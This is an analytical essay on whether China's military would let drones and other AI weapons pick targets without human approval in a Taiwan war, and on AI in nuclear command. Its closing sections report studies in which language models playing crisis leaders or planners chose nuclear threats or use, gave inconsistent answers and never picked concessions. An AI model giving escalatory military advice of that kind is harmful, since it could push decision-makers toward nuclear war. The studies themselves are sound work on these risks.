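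Some reports from Ukraine go further. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed account that in about mid-2024 Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times. They examined several wrecks, including that of a small Russian drone that hit a wall on 6 July 2026 while heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its debris killed three civilians. Ukraine has an interest in accusing Russia, but if the investigators are right, wreckage can sometimes reveal whether a machine chose its own target, which would make a Chinese breach easier to detect. *How AI drones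 are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year.

*Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang 2026) reports that the US military used AI more extensively in its 2026 campaign against Iran than in any previous war. This included Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analysed data from many sources and recommended possible operations. A *PLA Daily* commentator called this a "turning point" and saw the campaign as a reason to adopt AI faster. But it is a reason to adopt decision-support systems, not weapons that choose their own targets. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Jingdong Yuan (2026), a specialist in Chinese security policy at the University of Sydney, reviewed Chinese writing on the subject and found analysts who credit AI with making strikes much faster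 and more precise, and who also worry about the civilians such strikes have killed.

Beijing may also have learned about the risks of centralised command from the Iran war. Yuan notes that US and Israeli strikes killed much of Iran's top leadership in the first hours. A military that sends important decisions up to one man is especially vulnerable to such an attack, or to losing its links with the capital. The Party could respond by giving theatre commanders sealed orders that take effect if they lose contact with Beijing, and those orders might include permission for autonomous attacks. It would then have to trust its generals with authority that Xi's purges suggest he doesn't want them to have.

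Losses of drone operators would add to the pressure. Drone crews give away their position when they transmit, and Russian and Ukrainian forces hunt each other's operators. A brigade already short of trained operators would lose some of those it had and have little time to train replacements.

Speed matters most when both sides automate. CNAS (2021), a study by the Center for a New American Security, describes a hypothesis that Chinese scholars call the battlefield "singularity", in which combat becomes too fast for people to control and competition forces armies to hand decisions to machines. This remains a theory, and it fits some kinds of fighting much better than others. Seconds matter when a ship is shooting down missiles, but a landing takes days to prepare, and taking an extra minute would harm few of the decisions involved.

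The Party's political stake could outweigh all of this. A failed invasion could end Xi's rule. Political scientists say leaders are "gambling for resurrection" when they accept large risks for a small chance of winning because defeat would ruin them anyway. A leader in that position might approve a weapon he had thought too unreliable a month earlier.

### What would hold commanders back

The PLA would most fear hitting its own side. In a landing, Chinese vehicles would share beaches and roads with Taiwanese ones, many of them burned, muddy or covered in netting. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which can engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Those crews had air superiority, which the PLA could not count on. A Chinese commander might let a swarm choose targets 50 kilometres inland but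 not near the beach.

Unreliable software would also discourage the use of AI. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, a Ukrainian drone pilot whose unit tested AI targeting called it "raw, unfinished tech" and said it handled moving targets badly. Engineers can fix such problems during a war because they get real images and quick complaints from the front, but the fixes can stop working whenever the enemy changes its camouflage.

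Beijing would worry more about escalation than the brigade would. At the start of a war, China would have strong reasons to keep Japan out and to limit what the United States does. A swarm that attacked a Japanese patrol ship could bring Japan into the war. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that participants in a tabletop wargame run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution thought the United States should adopt safety rules on collisions and accidents for its uncrewed vehicles, even if China refused to adopt them or broke them. The PLA would likewise benefit from avoiding an accidental attack on a neutral ship, whatever rules its enemy followed.

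Leaders also need to be able to stop the fighting. If Xi agreed to a ceasefire, a weapon that kept attacking afterward could wreck it. This is a small problem for a drone that runs out of fuel in an hour, but a large one for a machine that waits underwater for weeks. The wish to control the political course of the war should therefore restrain the use of long-lasting weapons more than short-lived ones.

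### Two wargames with human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to the Taiwan scenario from the American side. In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president. A US carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and each team recommended rules for when a new AI weapon could fire. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it wasn't, and also varied how well trained the crew was. In the game's second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had killed Chinese militia members.

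Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. This gives some reason to doubt that armies will restrict AI because it is unreliable. But each comparison had only about 24 teams per side, so it could have detected only a large effect, and the players were mostly thinking about American priorities. PLA officers, who have written for years about untrustworthy systems, might respond differently.

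In a wargame that RAND published in 2020, players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. The speed of the machines also led to unintended escalation. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

A leader might also loosen control to deter an enemy, even if speed and jamming gave no reason to. Beijing could announce that its swarms would now attack without approval if anyone approached the landing area, hoping to frighten the United States away. This would work only if Washington believed it, so Beijing might feel pressure to prove the threat was real.

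### Which limits armies have kept

War doesn't destroy every restriction on weapons, but it can destroy one that takes away a weapon's main advantage. In 1930 the United States accepted a rule that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crew to safety, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Obeying the rule would have forced submarines to surface and give up the concealment that made them useful. A rule that drones must always be open to recall has the same weakness, because drones that followed it couldn't fight through jamming.

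Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Japan did use gas against Chinese troops, who could not reply in kind. In a 2007 study of twentieth-century wars, the political scientist James Morrow found that states' compliance with the laws of war closely matched their opponents', especially where both had ratified the relevant treaty. There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and neither side in a war could easily check what the other was doing.

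In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, compared submarine warfare, bombing and gas in the Second World War and argued that restraint depended largely on whether a weapon suited the way a military already liked to fight. On this theory, the PLA's preference for central control would discourage it from letting a brigade's drones choose their own targets. But the PLA also likes speed and massed fire, which would make it more willing to have headquarters approve an area on a map and launch hundreds of drones into it.

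This evidence suggests that the PLA would loosen its limits unevenly. Automatic defence against missiles and drones would probably come first, since other navies already accept it in peacetime. Automatic attacks on radars and warships in areas China had declared closed might follow, because they carry less risk to Chinese troops and civilians. Swarms choosing targets in towns or near a landing beach would come last, if at all. Control would probably be tightest in the opening days, while Beijing still hoped for a short war with few opponents. Heavy losses or American intervention would remove several of the reasons for caution at once.

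### Nuclear warning and planning

Human control over a nuclear launch is much more likely to survive. A leader makes that decision once, not 96 times, so approval takes little time. Xi accepted the principle in 2024, and it fits the Party's insistence on political control. China's pledge of no first use also helps, because a country that plans to retaliate after absorbing an attack does not have to respond within minutes. However, the Pentagon has reported that China is developing the ability to launch when its sensors detect incoming missiles. That would leave less time to decide, but a person would still make the decision.

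AI could still shape what that person believes. Qi Haotian of Peking University, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, argues that the hardest problem is AI embedded at many points in a large system of people and machines, rather than a machine "controlling the button". He also warns that the pace of battle could exceed what commanders can follow or "seduce" them into escalating.

Yuan found little public information on how far China has integrated AI into its nuclear command. The Chinese analysts he read have relatively little trust in AI for this purpose and insist on human intervention. They fear errors that nobody can explain, rushed decisions and analysis based on corrupted data. An enemy could cause recognition software to make mistakes by disguising its mobile launchers or contaminating the software's training data.

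An example with invented figures shows how several systems could mislead leaders together. Suppose that, at a tense moment, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a nuclear attack is under way. A warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. If it raises an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 9 per cent. If a second, fully independent system with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. But if both systems were trained on the same data and read the same sensors, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance may stay near 9 per cent. A leader could easily mistake the two matching reports for independent confirmation. The problem gets worse as AI spreads to more of the points that Qi describes.

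Conventional fighting could create a false alarm about a nuclear attack. China may run conventional and nuclear missiles through some of the same command networks, which specialists call entanglement. As Yuan explains, a strike on such a network could look like the start of an attack on the nuclear force, and leaders might feel they had to use their nuclear weapons or lose them. An American commander choosing targets with AI might not know that a radio station served both kinds of missile. AI that helps the United States find China's mobile launchers would add to this fear, even if Washington never planned to attack them.

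AI could also enter nuclear decisions through planning software. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight language models, four of them Chinese, on 151 nuclear crisis scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers chose threats.

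The results for DeepSeek matter most because PLA units have asked for tools based on its models. It gave the same answer all five times to only 25 per cent of the escalation questions. On 42 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. When the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often. A staff officer in a losing war would probably describe the situation that way. The questions were in English, while a PLA tool would use Chinese, newer models and its own documents, so the exact rates would differ.

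In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three American models play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2's escalation typically peaked at nuclear posturing in games without a deadline, and beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack in games with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of each scenario. Still, a Taiwan war would have many deadlines, such as the end of good weather in the strait or the arrival of American reinforcements.

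No model in Payne's games chose any of the eight options for conceding something, even when it was losing. He also built in accidents that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and told only the side that had suffered the accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began with such an accident. The two studies show that a planner who asked such a model for options might hear little about compromise and might get different advice if he asked again. They don't show what Xi or his generals would do.

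As a safeguard, staff could easily run the same question fifty times and show leaders how much the answers varied. This would not catch a model that gave the same wrong answer each time. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, Google's Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its responses.
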